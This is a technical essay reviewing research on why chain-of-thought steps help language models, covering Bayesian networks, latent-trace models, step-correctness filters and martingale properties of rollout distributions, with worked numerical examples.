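Language models have a similar limit. A transformer, the type of network behind most of them, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so one pass allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is. Writing a token and reading it back starts another pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long products in finite groups, where a solver can write down the running product after each element. Small transformers trained to write this chain solved the problem at every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. Without a chain, accuracy fell as the sequences grew, to the level a single pass can reach.

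Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea to what a model can learn from data. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which can be described briefly, so by ordinary measures of information it learned almost nothing. They conclude that the information in an object depends on how much computation the observer can do.

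*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) defines the usefulness of a chain as I(Y; Z | X), where *X* is a mathematics problem, *Z* is the chain and *Y* is the correct answer. This quantity is zero for every chain a model writes from the problem alone. Guo measures a different quantity, the uncertainty of a separate model, Qwen3-8B, about the words of the answer as it reads the chain. That uncertainty can fall because Qwen3-8B hadn't already worked out the answer. The fall doesn't measure usable information either, because usable information scores predictions against the correct answer, and a model can become certain of a wrong one. Guo also reports a score against the correct answer, which tended to level off as the chains went on, with no consistent difference between chains that ended in right and wrong answers.

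### Joining links that a model learned separately

A model may also fail to use what it has learned because it learned the relevant facts in different places. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of asking whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Most people can answer without having studied what Greek philosophers owned, presumably by joining facts they learned separately.

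*Why think step-by-step?* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2023; revised with Li later that year) proposes that reasoning steps help when training data are local, meaning that things that strongly influence each other often appear together, but the two things in the question rarely do.

Suppose that *A* influences *B*, *B* influences *C*, and *A* has no other effect on *C*. Each variable is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it 90% of the time. So *B* is 1 with probability 0.9 if *A* is 1 and with probability 0.1 if *A* is 0, and *C* depends on *B* in the same way. Adding up the two routes gives

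P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that has often seen *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*, guesses 0.5 when asked directly for the probability of *C* given *A*. It can do better by going through *B*. If *B* has probability 0.9 given *A*, and *C* has probability 0.9 with *B* and 0.1 without it, a model that has learned these links perfectly gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it has learned them only halfway, and averages each true probability with a uniform guess of 0.5, then 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3. It then gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is well short of 0.82 but closer than the direct guess.

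The paper's theorem covers any number of variables in a line, each depending only on the one before. In training, the model sees only neighbouring pairs. It minimises its prediction error plus a term that pulls its predictions towards uniform probabilities. For neighbours, the result is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. For all other pairs, it is a uniform guess. Going through the intermediate variables then gives, on average,

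λp + (1 − λ)/k

where *p* is the true probability, *k* is the number of values each variable can take, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The direct estimate is 1/k. The distance from the truth is therefore only 1 − λ times as large as for the direct estimate, and the squared bias shrinks by the square of that factor. In the example, λ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.5 is again 0.58.

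The proof adds one link at a time. When a mixture of the truth and a uniform guess passes through another link, the true part becomes the true probability for the next variable, the uniform part stays uniform, and the link mixes in more uniform guessing. The uniform part stays uniform only if, for each value of the next variable, the probabilities of reaching it from all the values of the previous variable add up to one. They do in the example, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The strict improvement also requires that *p* differs from 1/k, because otherwise the direct guess is already right.

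The improvement can be small because λ shrinks with every link. With four half-learned links instead of two, the true probability is 0.70, while the estimate through the intermediate variables is 0.51.

### The experiments with Bayesian networks

To test the idea, the researchers generated 100 Bayesian networks, each with 100 true-or-false variables and 100 random links. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable. In each network, the researchers took the 50 pairs with the highest mutual information that had no direct link, and held out 25 at random, so that the two variables in a held-out pair would never appear together in the local training data. They kept the ten networks whose held-out pairs were most strongly related and trained a separate transformer with 33 million parameters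 for each, using a million samples.

Each sample was a short text with lines such as "X42=1". In the main conditions, it covered only a neighbourhood of the network, meaning one variable and every variable within a randomly chosen number of links from it. The researchers also dropped each variable from the sample with a probability of 20%, so the model saw many different combinations of variables.

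After training, they used three main methods to estimate the probability of a target variable given an observed one:

- In direct prediction, the prompt gives the observed variable and its value, followed by the name of the target. The estimate is the probability the model assigns to "1" as the next token.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers choose the smallest set of variables that blocks every route of influence between the observed variable and the target. The model fills in their values before it reaches the target. The researchers repeat this ten times and average the estimates.
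- In free generation, the model chooses the intermediate variables as well as their values, and continues until it writes the name of the target. The researchers again average over ten runs.

The scaffold usually contained only one or two variables, according to conference slides by Prystawski, Li and Goodman. As a control, the model also filled in the same number of variables from outside the scaffold.

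The first version of the paper gives these mean squared errors for the held-out pairs, based on 1,000 estimates per method and condition:

| Training data | Direct | Scaffolded | Free | Irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods (geometric sizes) | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| Neighbourhoods (Zipfian sizes) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| All variables in every sample | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
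| Neighbourhoods from the wrong network (geometric sizes) | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Neighbourhoods from the wrong network (Zipfian sizes) | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The researchers drew the neighbourhood sizes from two distributions, geometric and Zipfian. With the geometric sizes, free generation reduced the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) from about 0.19 to about 0.10. In the revised version, the variables the model chose blocked every route between the observed variable and the target 71% of the time. Free generation still did about as well as scaffolded generation, so an incomplete set of steps was often good enough.

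The steps didn't help when the model could learn the relationship directly. In the first version, the models trained on all the variables had seen the "held-out" pairs together, and free generation was less accurate than direct prediction, with an error of 0.010 against 0.002. The revised version removed one variable of each held-out pair from these samples, and free generation still had no substantial advantage. Steps were also unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in local training data, for which direct prediction had an error of 0.003 to 0.004 in the revised version.

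Filling in irrelevant variables didn't help in any condition, so the extra text alone can't explain the gain. Filling in relevant variables helped little when models were trained on neighbourhoods from the wrong network. The variables in those samples mostly had little influence on one another, so the models had no reliable relationships to combine. Their estimates stayed close to each target's overall frequency, whereas the theorem predicts a uniform guess. The authors acknowledge that they haven't explained this difference.

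A model trained on local data and using free generation also needed less training than a model that predicted directly after seeing all the variables, including the pairs in question. In the paper's revised version, the first model needed about 200 million tokens of training and the second about 650 million to reach the same accuracy.

These are small models in a simple artificial world, and the authors limit their claim to chains that a model writes without worked examples in the prompt. Still, the results clearly show steps improving a prediction without new data. The model received one observation about each case, and the correct probability given that observation never changed. The model had learned the links in training, and the steps let it combine them.

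Arithmetic has the same structure, but its links are certain. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. The model can still compute 7 × 26 by chaining 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

### Sampled values and observed values

The estimate of 0.82 averages over both values of *B*, but a single chain contains only one value, which the model has picked at random. Suppose that it has learned both links perfectly. After *A* = 1, it writes *B* = 1 with probability 0.9 and then gives *C* a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it writes *B* = 0 and gives *C* a probability of 0.1. Neither figure is the correct probability given *A* = 1. Only their average is:

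0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If someone had observed that *B* was 1, then 0.9 would be the right probability that *C* is 1. Among cases with *A* = 1, *B* is 1 in 98.8% of those where *C* is 1 and in 50% of those where *C* is 0. This likelihood ratio of 1.98 raises the odds that *C* is 1 from 4.56 to 9. When the model samples *B* = 1 instead, the likelihood ratio is 1, because the model would write it 90% of the time whatever *C* is, so the odds should stay at 4.56. But the text is the same in both cases, and the model treats its own guess as an observation.

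The model's uncertainty about *C* falls by the same amount when it guesses *B* as when it observes *B*. Given *A* = 1, the entropy of *C* is 0.68 bits, and it falls to 0.47 bits once the model has a value for *B*, whether that value is 1 or 0. The drop of 0.21 bits reflects information gained about *C* only if *B* was observed.

Averaging over chains reduces the error from guessing. In the example, estimates from single chains have a standard deviation of 0.24, which falls to 0.08 when ten chains are averaged. Prystawski and Goodman found the same pattern in their networks. Scaffolded and free generation did worse than direct prediction with only one or two sampled chains, but better with more than three. But averaging can't correct badly learned links. With half-learned links, the average settles at 0.58 no matter how many chains the model writes.

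Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, describe ordinary language models in the same terms. The total probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could lead to it:

m(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

Here *a* is an answer, and the sum is over every possible chain *z*. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this total differs from the probability the model gives when it answers without a chain. In the example, the total is 0.82 and the probability without a chain is 0.5. Self-consistency, a common method, estimates the answer with the largest total by sampling several chains and returning the most frequent answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead raise the totals to a power and rescale them. This helps select an answer, but the results are no longer suitable as probabilities, since squaring and rescaling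 would turn 0.82 into 0.95.

Another approach avoids picking a single token. *ThinkRouter* (2026) describes models that feed back a blend of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, to keep more than one line of reasoning open. In the example, the model would receive a blend of "1" and "0" instead of a definite value for *B*. A neural network's response to a blend isn't necessarily the average of its responses to the parts, so the result may not be exactly 0.82.

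None of this matters much if the earlier text determines the next value. The third side of the triangle is 13 cm in every correct chain, so one chain from a competent model is enough.

Sometimes even averaging over chains gives the wrong probability. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. Without that information, the model picks a box at random. Because every choice in its training data led to the prize, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picks. Averaging over many runs therefore still gives a probability of 1, but the model finds the prize only half the time.

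Their remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which is evidence about its effects but not its causes. The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice revealed its location, but the model's own choice does not. A model could make a similar mistake in a chain of thought. People who write down a precise figure have often looked it up, so a model trained on their text may learn to trust precise figures, including those it has made up.

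### Steps that bring data from outside

The proof that I(Y; Z | X) = 0 assumes that the chain comes only from the question and independent random numbers. A search result can break this assumption, because the text of a retrieved page may depend on the correct answer. If the model looks up *B* and finds that it is 1, then the correct probability of *C* is 0.9, and the model no longer needs to average over both values of *B*. The same applies when an experimenter adds real evidence to the prompt. The search query is still the model's own output, so it isn't evidence, but the retrieved text may be. A page that copies an earlier result adds no new evidence.

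In the algebra example, the tutor can get new data by asking the student another question. Xu and Yu suggest (−3)², for which the correct rule gives 9, the sign mistake gives −9 and the multiplication mistake gives −6. Suppose the student follows one of the two mistaken rules 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of the other two answers at random. A reply of −6 then has a probability of 0.9 under the multiplication mistake and 0.05 under the sign mistake, a likelihood ratio of 18. If the two explanations started out equally likely, the multiplication mistake is now 95% likely. Asking for (−2)³ would be less useful, because the sign mistake gives −8, which is also the correct answer. The tutor couldn't tell from that reply whether the student makes the sign mistake or understands the rule and slipped the first time.

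A program's output may or may not be new data. If the model writes and runs a program to multiply 7 by 26, the result follows from the question, so it adds no ordinary information about the answer. The same is true of test results if the context already includes both the code and the tests. These outputs still add usable information, because the model might have got the result wrong on its own. A program that reads a database or a thermometer can supply data that the model could not have derived from the question. In both cases, if the program works correctly, the model can treat the output as an observed value, which it can't do with a value it has sampled itself.

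## Steps as evidence about the task or about earlier errors

Bayes' rule can describe chain of thought exactly if the unknown is something other than the correct answer. Researchers have treated the unknown as the task the user has in mind, the correctness of each step, or the chain itself. Each choice changes what counts as evidence, which is never just the steps the model writes for a new question.

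### Inferring the task from worked examples

Early chain-of-thought prompts contained a few solved questions with their steps written out, followed by a new question. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse such prompts in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*. In one of their examples, the task is to double a country's calling code. One solved question gives the US code, 1, and then the answer, 2. The new question is about Japan. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 when the solved questions included the codes, but not when they included only the final answers.

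In their model, a question Z₀ leads through intermediate steps to an output Z_H. Each item depends on all the earlier ones, on random noise and on a hidden task θ*:

Z_h = F_θ*(Z₀, …, Z_h₋₁, noise)

The examples in a prompt share the same task and are independent given that task. This idea extends *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept from its prompt.

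Suppose that a model trains on documents of the same form, each with many examples of a single task, and that some prior distribution determines how common each task is. With unlimited documents and a large enough network, the best predictor of the next step is the true conditional probability. Hu and colleagues prove that such a model, given a prompt with examples, answers with probability

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | new question, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

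where the sum is over all tasks θ. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. For example, "code 1, answer 2" fits both doubling and adding one. If these are the only candidates and were equally common in training, the model should answer 162 for Japan half the time and 82 the other half. A second example, "France has code 33, so the answer is 66", rules out adding one.

The evidence about the task in this result comes from the examples in the prompt (and sometimes from the new question, if its wording suggests a task), not from the steps the model writes for the new question. If the prompt contains only the US example and the model happens to write "81 × 2", it will almost certainly answer 162, but that step is no evidence about whether the user wanted doubling. The formula sums over everything the model might write between question and answer, so the weights on the tasks depend only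 on the prompt.

Hu and colleagues blur this distinction in their conclusion by suggesting that the long chains used for olympiad problems, with their backtracking and checking, concentrate the posterior over the task. But their proof covers longer chains in the worked examples, which provide more information on average because someone who knew the task wrote them.

### How fast the error falls

Their main theorem bounds the error for a finite set of tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

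error ≤ C × H b* |Θ′| e^(−λn) / (δ √π(θ*)) + pretraining error

Here *n* is the number of examples, *H* is the number of steps, |Θ′| is the number of tasks whose answers would differ from the true task's, π(θ*) is the prior probability of the true task, *b*\* is a bound on how far the model's log-probabilities can be from the true ones, and *C* is a constant. The important quantity is λ, the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the true task and any task in Θ′. This distance measures how easily a single example distinguishes two tasks.

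Suppose an example shows a certain pattern 90% of the time under the true task and 10% of the time under a rival. Under the true task, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is then 1/9 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The average of its square root is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Because the examples are independent, these averages multiply, and the rival's support shrinks exponentially. After ten examples, the average square root of the combined ratio is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

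A model does not need to distinguish between two tasks that always give the same answers. Hu and colleagues mention Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which reach the same result through different steps.

Error here means the divergence between the model's answers and the answers, including noise, that the true task generates. If the training documents often contained mistakes on some task, a model that reproduced those mistakes at the same rate would have no error. So the theorem is about matching the training data, and concerns correctness only if the data are correct.

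It also requires that the pretraining documents come from the assumed model, that the task appear among them, and that training find the best possible parameters. To bound the pretraining error, Hu and colleagues assume that every possible step has at least a fixed positive probability after any history. This assumption fits prose better than arithmetic, where most continuations are wrong.

Commercial models may not meet these conditions. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that models such as GPT-3.5 violate the martingale property in synthetic experiments, and argued that they are therefore not Bayesian. Hu and colleagues reply that their own theorem assumes pretraining on data from the latent variable model, which may not hold for commercial systems. The theorem is therefore consistent with Falck and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't establish how commercial systems work.

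The paper's own experiments mostly used small transformers trained on suitable data. The transformer had to predict the output of a random two-layer neural network or a random decision tree from examples. The logarithm of the squared error fell roughly in a straight line up to about 20 examples for the networks and 65 for the trees, as expected under exponential decay, and then levelled off. Examples that showed the values of the network's hidden units helped a great deal, while examples that showed its output weights helped only slightly, even though those weights are part of the task the transformer has to infer.

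Another test gave GPT-4 equations between cities, in which each name stands for a longitude, so that Paris + Beijing = 118. Each prompt had ten examples. Across 200 test equations, accuracy was 59.5% without steps and 81.5% with full steps. Accuracy fell to 2.5% when the steps contained true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations. Adding some useful steps to these facts raised it to 66% in one version and 80% in another.

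In theory, an ideal Bayesian predictor does at least as well with steps as without them, averaged over tasks. It can do worse on a single task, so the 2.5% result with irrelevant facts doesn't contradict the theorem. But those prompts still contained the questions and answers that gave 59.5% on their own, and a predictor that knew the facts were irrelevant could have ignored them. GPT-4 probably copied the format of the examples and filled its own chain of thought with useless facts.

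### Inferring which steps are wrong

*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, ICML 2026) treats the correctness of each step as the unknown. It uses a hidden Markov model in which the hidden states are whether each step is correct and the observations are the steps' confidence scores. Whether a step is correct depends only on whether the previous step was, and each score depends only on whether its own step is correct. The forward-backward algorithm then computes the probability that each step is correct given all the scores, including those of later steps.

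In an invented example, a chain has three steps. The first step is correct with probability 0.9, and so is any step that follows a correct one. After an error, every later step is wrong. A correct step gets a high score 80% of the time, and a wrong step gets one 20% of the time. The three scores are high, low and high, in that order.

The forward pass keeps two numbers per step, the joint probability of the scores so far with a correct step and with a wrong one:

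- Step 1: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for correct and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for wrong, so the step is correct with probability 0.973.
- Step 2: 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.130 and (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.02) × 0.8 = 0.074, which gives 0.638.
- Step 3: 0.130 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.093 and (0.130 × 0.1 + 0.074) × 0.2 = 0.017, which gives 0.843.

The backward pass computes how probable the later scores are under each state. If step 2 is correct, a high third score has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If step 2 is wrong, that probability is 0.2. Multiplying these by the forward numbers for step 2 gives 0.096 and 0.015, so the probability that step 2 is correct rises from 0.638 to 0.867. The same procedure gives 0.971 for step 1.

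| Step | Scores up to this step | All scores, third one high | All scores, third one low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.867 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.843 or 0.252 | 0.843 | 0.252 |

In this example, no step can be more likely to be correct than the one before it, however high its own score. Saravanakumar and colleagues call the general effect "sequential contamination": an early error makes every later step less likely to be correct. A method that judges each step only by its own score does not account for this effect.

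On MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, the method reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 76% compared with the best heuristic baseline. Using the probabilities to decide when the model should reconsider its work raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points at twice the token budget. Some of that gain may come from the extra tokens.

Errors tend to follow errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured mistakes in tracking the state of a problem and found them in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% of steps after a mistaken one. More than 90% of the steps after a mistake were therefore free of that kind of mistake, but a step can be sound in itself and still use a wrong number from an earlier one. The result of a model that classes steps as correct or wrong therefore depends on what counts as correct. Language models can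 also go back and repair an error, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out, so the probability of moving from wrong to correct should be above zero.

The scores are a bigger problem, because the calculation treats them as independent given the hidden states. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) use a similar two-state model to predict whether a chain's final answer will be correct. They make this prediction while the chain is still in progress, so they can use only the forward pass. Each observation summarises the text so far, so neighbouring observations overlap heavily, and they call the model "misspecified".

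Their results show that better calibration doesn't guarantee better discrimination. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the filter with plain confidence scores gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average (its mean squared error was 0.182 lower). But its score for ranking correct chains above incorrect ones was 0.107 below the best baseline's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrases that signalled doubt or self-correction were more useful on the hardest problems in another set, where they improved the ranking score by 0.110. The 76% reduction in calibration error therefore doesn't show how well *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* separates good chains from bad ones.

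A known final answer is also evidence about the steps. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet et al., 2025) gives each step a hidden label, true or false. Its method searches for labels that, together with the correct answer, have a high probability according to a language model. It flips one label at a time, always keeps a flip that raises this probability and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, the method got 91% to 96% of the labels right with four small models. Asking the same models directly, with the correct answer in the prompt, got at most 69% right. On GSM8K, the method got 61% to 75% right. The researchers planted most of the errors themselves, and they note that accuracy can depend on the kind of error.

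They then trained models to predict the labels without access to the answer. On logic puzzles with three deductions, negating the statements that one of these models classified as false raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54% to 87%.

### Inferring the chain from the answer

Richardson, Feng and colleagues, in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, use the name "latent-trace model" for the view that an answer's total probability is a sum over chains, with the chain (or trace) as a hidden variable. If the answer is known, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over chains:

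p(z | x, a) = p(z | x) p(a | x, z) / Σ p(z′ | x) p(a | x, z′)

Here *x* is the question, *a* is the answer, *z* is a chain, and the sum is over all possible chains *z′*. The answer is now the evidence used to infer the unknown chain.

A right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm and an area of 30 cm². Suppose that a model asked for the perimeter derives it properly 50% of the time, computes the area by mistake 20% of the time, and adds only the two legs 30% of the time, which gives 17. If the model answers 30, the probability that it derived the perimeter properly is 0.5 / 0.7 = 71%. Learning that the answer is correct also raises the probability that the model computed the area by mistake, from 20% to 29%.

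*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) proposed training a model to sample chains from this posterior, which nobody can compute directly because there are too many chains. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) is another early example. Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to questions about images in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*.

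*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* trains two models in turn. One is the reasoning model, which sees only the question. The other is a sampler, *q*, which also sees a correct answer as a hint. The method relies on a lower bound:

log P(correct | x) ≥ E[ log p(correct | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, hint) ‖ p(z | x) )

The average E is over chains from the sampler. The first term on the right favours chains that lead to a correct answer, and the second penalises chains that the reasoning model would be unlikely to write without the hint. The two sides are equal when the sampler matches the true posterior. Training has two stages:

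- The reasoning model writes several chains for each question, and the sampler learns to imitate them. Each chain's weight is the share of correct answers that follow it.
- The sampler writes chains with the hint in view, and the reasoning model learns from them. A chain's weight is its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it, times its chance of leading to a correct answer.

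For long chains, the ratio in the second stage varies too much to use, so the researchers replace it with its geometric mean per token. They acknowledge that this introduces bias. If a chain of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.99 per token, the full ratio is about 0.00004, but the method uses 0.99. So a chain that the hint made over 20,000 times more likely keeps nearly all of its weight.

Simpler methods also select chains by their answers. In rejection sampling, developers generate many chains, keep those that reach the correct answer and train on them. The variational analysis shows that this implicitly weights questions by how often the model already solves them. If the model attempts each question ten times, a question it solves eight times contributes eight times as many chains as one it solves once.

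None of these methods checks whether a selected chain produced the answer. The area calculation passes because its result is 30. A sampler given the hint can produce post-hoc reasoning by working backwards from the answer.

Richardson and colleagues deliberately use this order in a prompting method. The model first lists candidate answers with its confidence in each, then writes reasoning for each one. The method treats the confidences as priors and combines the scores of the steps into a likelihood. But Bayes' rule compares the probability of the *same* evidence under different answers. This method scores one text for "yes" and another for "no", so the result measures how well the model can argue for each answer.

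The formula for the posterior holds even if the steps have no effect on the answer. If a model determines its answer from the question alone, p(a | x, z) is the same for every chain it might write. The posterior over chains then equals the prior, so knowing the answer gives no information about the chain.

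## When growing certainty means growing accuracy

A rollout distribution gives the probability of each final answer from a given point in a chain of thought. Rollout distributions, treated as beliefs about the model's own answer A, obey Bayes' rule and the martingale property whether the model is good or bad. Whether they also move towards the correct answer Y depends on the model and the question.

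### Why rollouts obey Bayes' rule for any model

Suppose a model is partway through the triangle problem. Of 100 rollouts from that point, 60 end at 30 cm and 40 at 32 cm. In 50 of them, the next step works out the third side, and 40 of those end at 30 cm. The other 50 go straight to the sum, and 20 of those end at 30 cm.

If the model now works out the third side, the share of 30 cm rises to 40/50 = 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The prior is 0.6, and the step appears in 40 of the 60 rollouts that end at 30 cm and in 50 of all 100, so the posterior is

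(40/60) / (50/100) × 0.6 = 0.8

If the model goes straight to the sum, the share drops to 0.4. The two steps are equally likely, so the expected share after the step is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6, the same as before.

The same holds for any partial chain *h*, next step *s* and final answer *a*:

p(a | h, s) = [ p(s | h, a) / p(s | h) ] × p(a | h)

Σ p(s | h) p(a | h, s) = p(a | h)

The first line is Bayes' rule, and the second is the martingale property, with the sum over all possible next steps. Both follow from the joint distribution over steps and answers that the model's sampling defines. They hold even if *a* is wrong or *s* makes no sense.

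Probability theorists call such a sequence a Doob martingale, meaning the expected value of a fixed future quantity, recalculated as information comes in. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the same fact to robots. A robot's probability of completing its task, given everything it has done so far, is a Doob martingale even if the robot performs poorly.

A model's rollouts would also obey Bayes' rule perfectly if it ignored the question, wrote "I'll say 32 cm" half the time and "I'll say 30 cm" the other half, and then stuck to its choice. Its rollout distribution would start at 50–50 and jump to certainty, but the average over both choices would still be 50–50. So we can't judge the quality of a model's reasoning from the fact that its rollouts obey Bayes' rule.

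Because of the martingale property, the share of correct rollouts, averaged over all chains for a question, is the same at every position and equals the model's accuracy on that question. But entropy falls on average, by the mutual information between the next step and A. In the example, it starts at 0.97 bits and averages 0.85 bits after the step. Like the martingale property, a fall in average entropy is therefore not a sign of good reasoning.

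### When the identity fails

The argument requires the rollouts to use the same sampling procedure as the chain. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) generated each chain at a temperature of 0.1 and the rollouts at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, so the rollouts were more random than the chain, and the average need not stay constant. It need not stay constant for forced answers either, because the instruction to answer at once changes what the model does next.

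Other martingale tests can fail for more interesting reasons. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck et al., 2024) describes a test that uses a series of data points. Given the same observations, the model should assign any given value the same probability for the next data point as for a later one. These forecasts are about different unknowns, and generating text doesn't force them to agree. A model could give heads a probability of 70% on the next coin toss and 50% on the one after. The Martingale Score can also detect a failure, because it uses a judge's reading of the text instead of rollouts.

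The identity also fails if we select chains by their outcome. Of the 60 rollouts that end at 30 cm, 40 pass through the step that gives a share of 0.8 and 20 pass through the step that gives 0.4. The average share across these 60 rollouts rises from 0.6 before the step to 0.67 after it. Across the 40 rollouts that end at 32 cm, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It defines a partial chain's "potential" as the probability that the chain will lead to a correct final answer. Among chains that end correctly, the average potential never falls as the chain grows. The paper connects this result with the intuition that a chain accumulates evidence. But the proof also applies to the model that picks 30 or 32 cm at random, so the rise comes from selecting the successful chains afterwards.

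Bachmann and colleagues then measured the potential with 128 rollouts per partial chain, on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition that the models solved only some of the time. The potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the correct chains, depending on the model. In Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two reasoning models, 36% of correct chains contained a sharp rise and 18% a sharp fall. These erratic curves are consistent with the theorem, which is about the average over chains, although the researchers see a conflict.

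*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeated the measurement on 47 failed runs by software agents, each 40 to 100 steps long. Because the runs were selected for failure, the probability of success had to fall on average, but the timing of the fall is a finding about the agents. The decisive loss came at a median of 28% of the way through, and no run lost the task only at its last step.

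Choosing the measurement points after a chain has ended can have a similar effect. A chain's halfway point depends on its total length, which may be related to whether the chain succeeded. Zhao and colleagues warn of this problem with robots, where choosing a point after watching the whole attempt can bias an average that would be unbiased at any fixed time.

### Certainty and correctness

Many methods nevertheless treat falling entropy as a sign of progress, for example by stopping a chain once entropy is low. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask what would justify this. Some earlier researchers assumed that lower entropy means fewer plausible solutions, and others that training a model to be correct links its uncertainty to correctness. Neither idea explains why the answer that gains probability should be the right one.

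They define two quantities for each step. Let *p*ₖ be the probability, after step *k*, that the model's final answer will be correct, and *H*ₖ the entropy of its distribution over all final answers. Then

entropy reduction: δₖ = Hₖ₋₁ − Hₖ

true-answer gain: Δₖ = log (pₖ / pₖ₋₁)

The first measures how much more predictable A has become, and the second how much more likely A is to equal Y. An experimenter can compute the second only with an answer key. The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that, for every *k* at which entropy can fall,

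E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] ≥ εₖ > 0

Under this assumption, a step that reduces the entropy also raises the log-probability of the correct answer, on average over questions and the chains the model writes. Individual steps may be exceptions, and the assumption doesn't cover steps that leave the entropy unchanged or raise it.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show with a counterexample that the assumption can fail. There are two possible answers, and the model will give the correct one with probability 0.5. The next step moves this to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The expected true-answer gain is

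½ log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1/0.5) = −0.74 bits

The average probability of a correct answer is still 0.5, so the model hasn't become less accurate. The expected gain is negative because a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the logarithm more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 does. Meanwhile, the model's answer has become easier to predict, by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits on average.

### What the definitions imply

Several further conclusions follow from the definitions and the martingale property alone, without any experiment. The first is that the counterexample's negative sign is unavoidable when the average includes every step. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

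E[log pₖ] ≤ log E[pₖ] = log pₖ₋₁

and E[Δₖ] ≤ 0. The two sides are equal only if the step never changes the probability of a correct answer. This applies to an excellent model as much as to a poor one, provided that *p*ₖ₋₁ is above zero and the rollouts match the chain's sampling. If the gain were a plain difference in probability, its average would be exactly zero.

Ton and colleagues' inequality has the opposite sign because it averages over different cases. It concerns a reader who has the correct probabilities for Y, so each answer is right as often as the reader expects. Here the right answer to each question is fixed, and the steps the model samples do not depend on it.

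The assumption can therefore hold only because it is limited to steps that reduce entropy. If those steps have a positive average gain, the remaining steps must have a negative average gain that at least cancels it. If, at some point in the reasoning, every step the model could write reduced entropy, the assumption would fail there, as it does in the counterexample.

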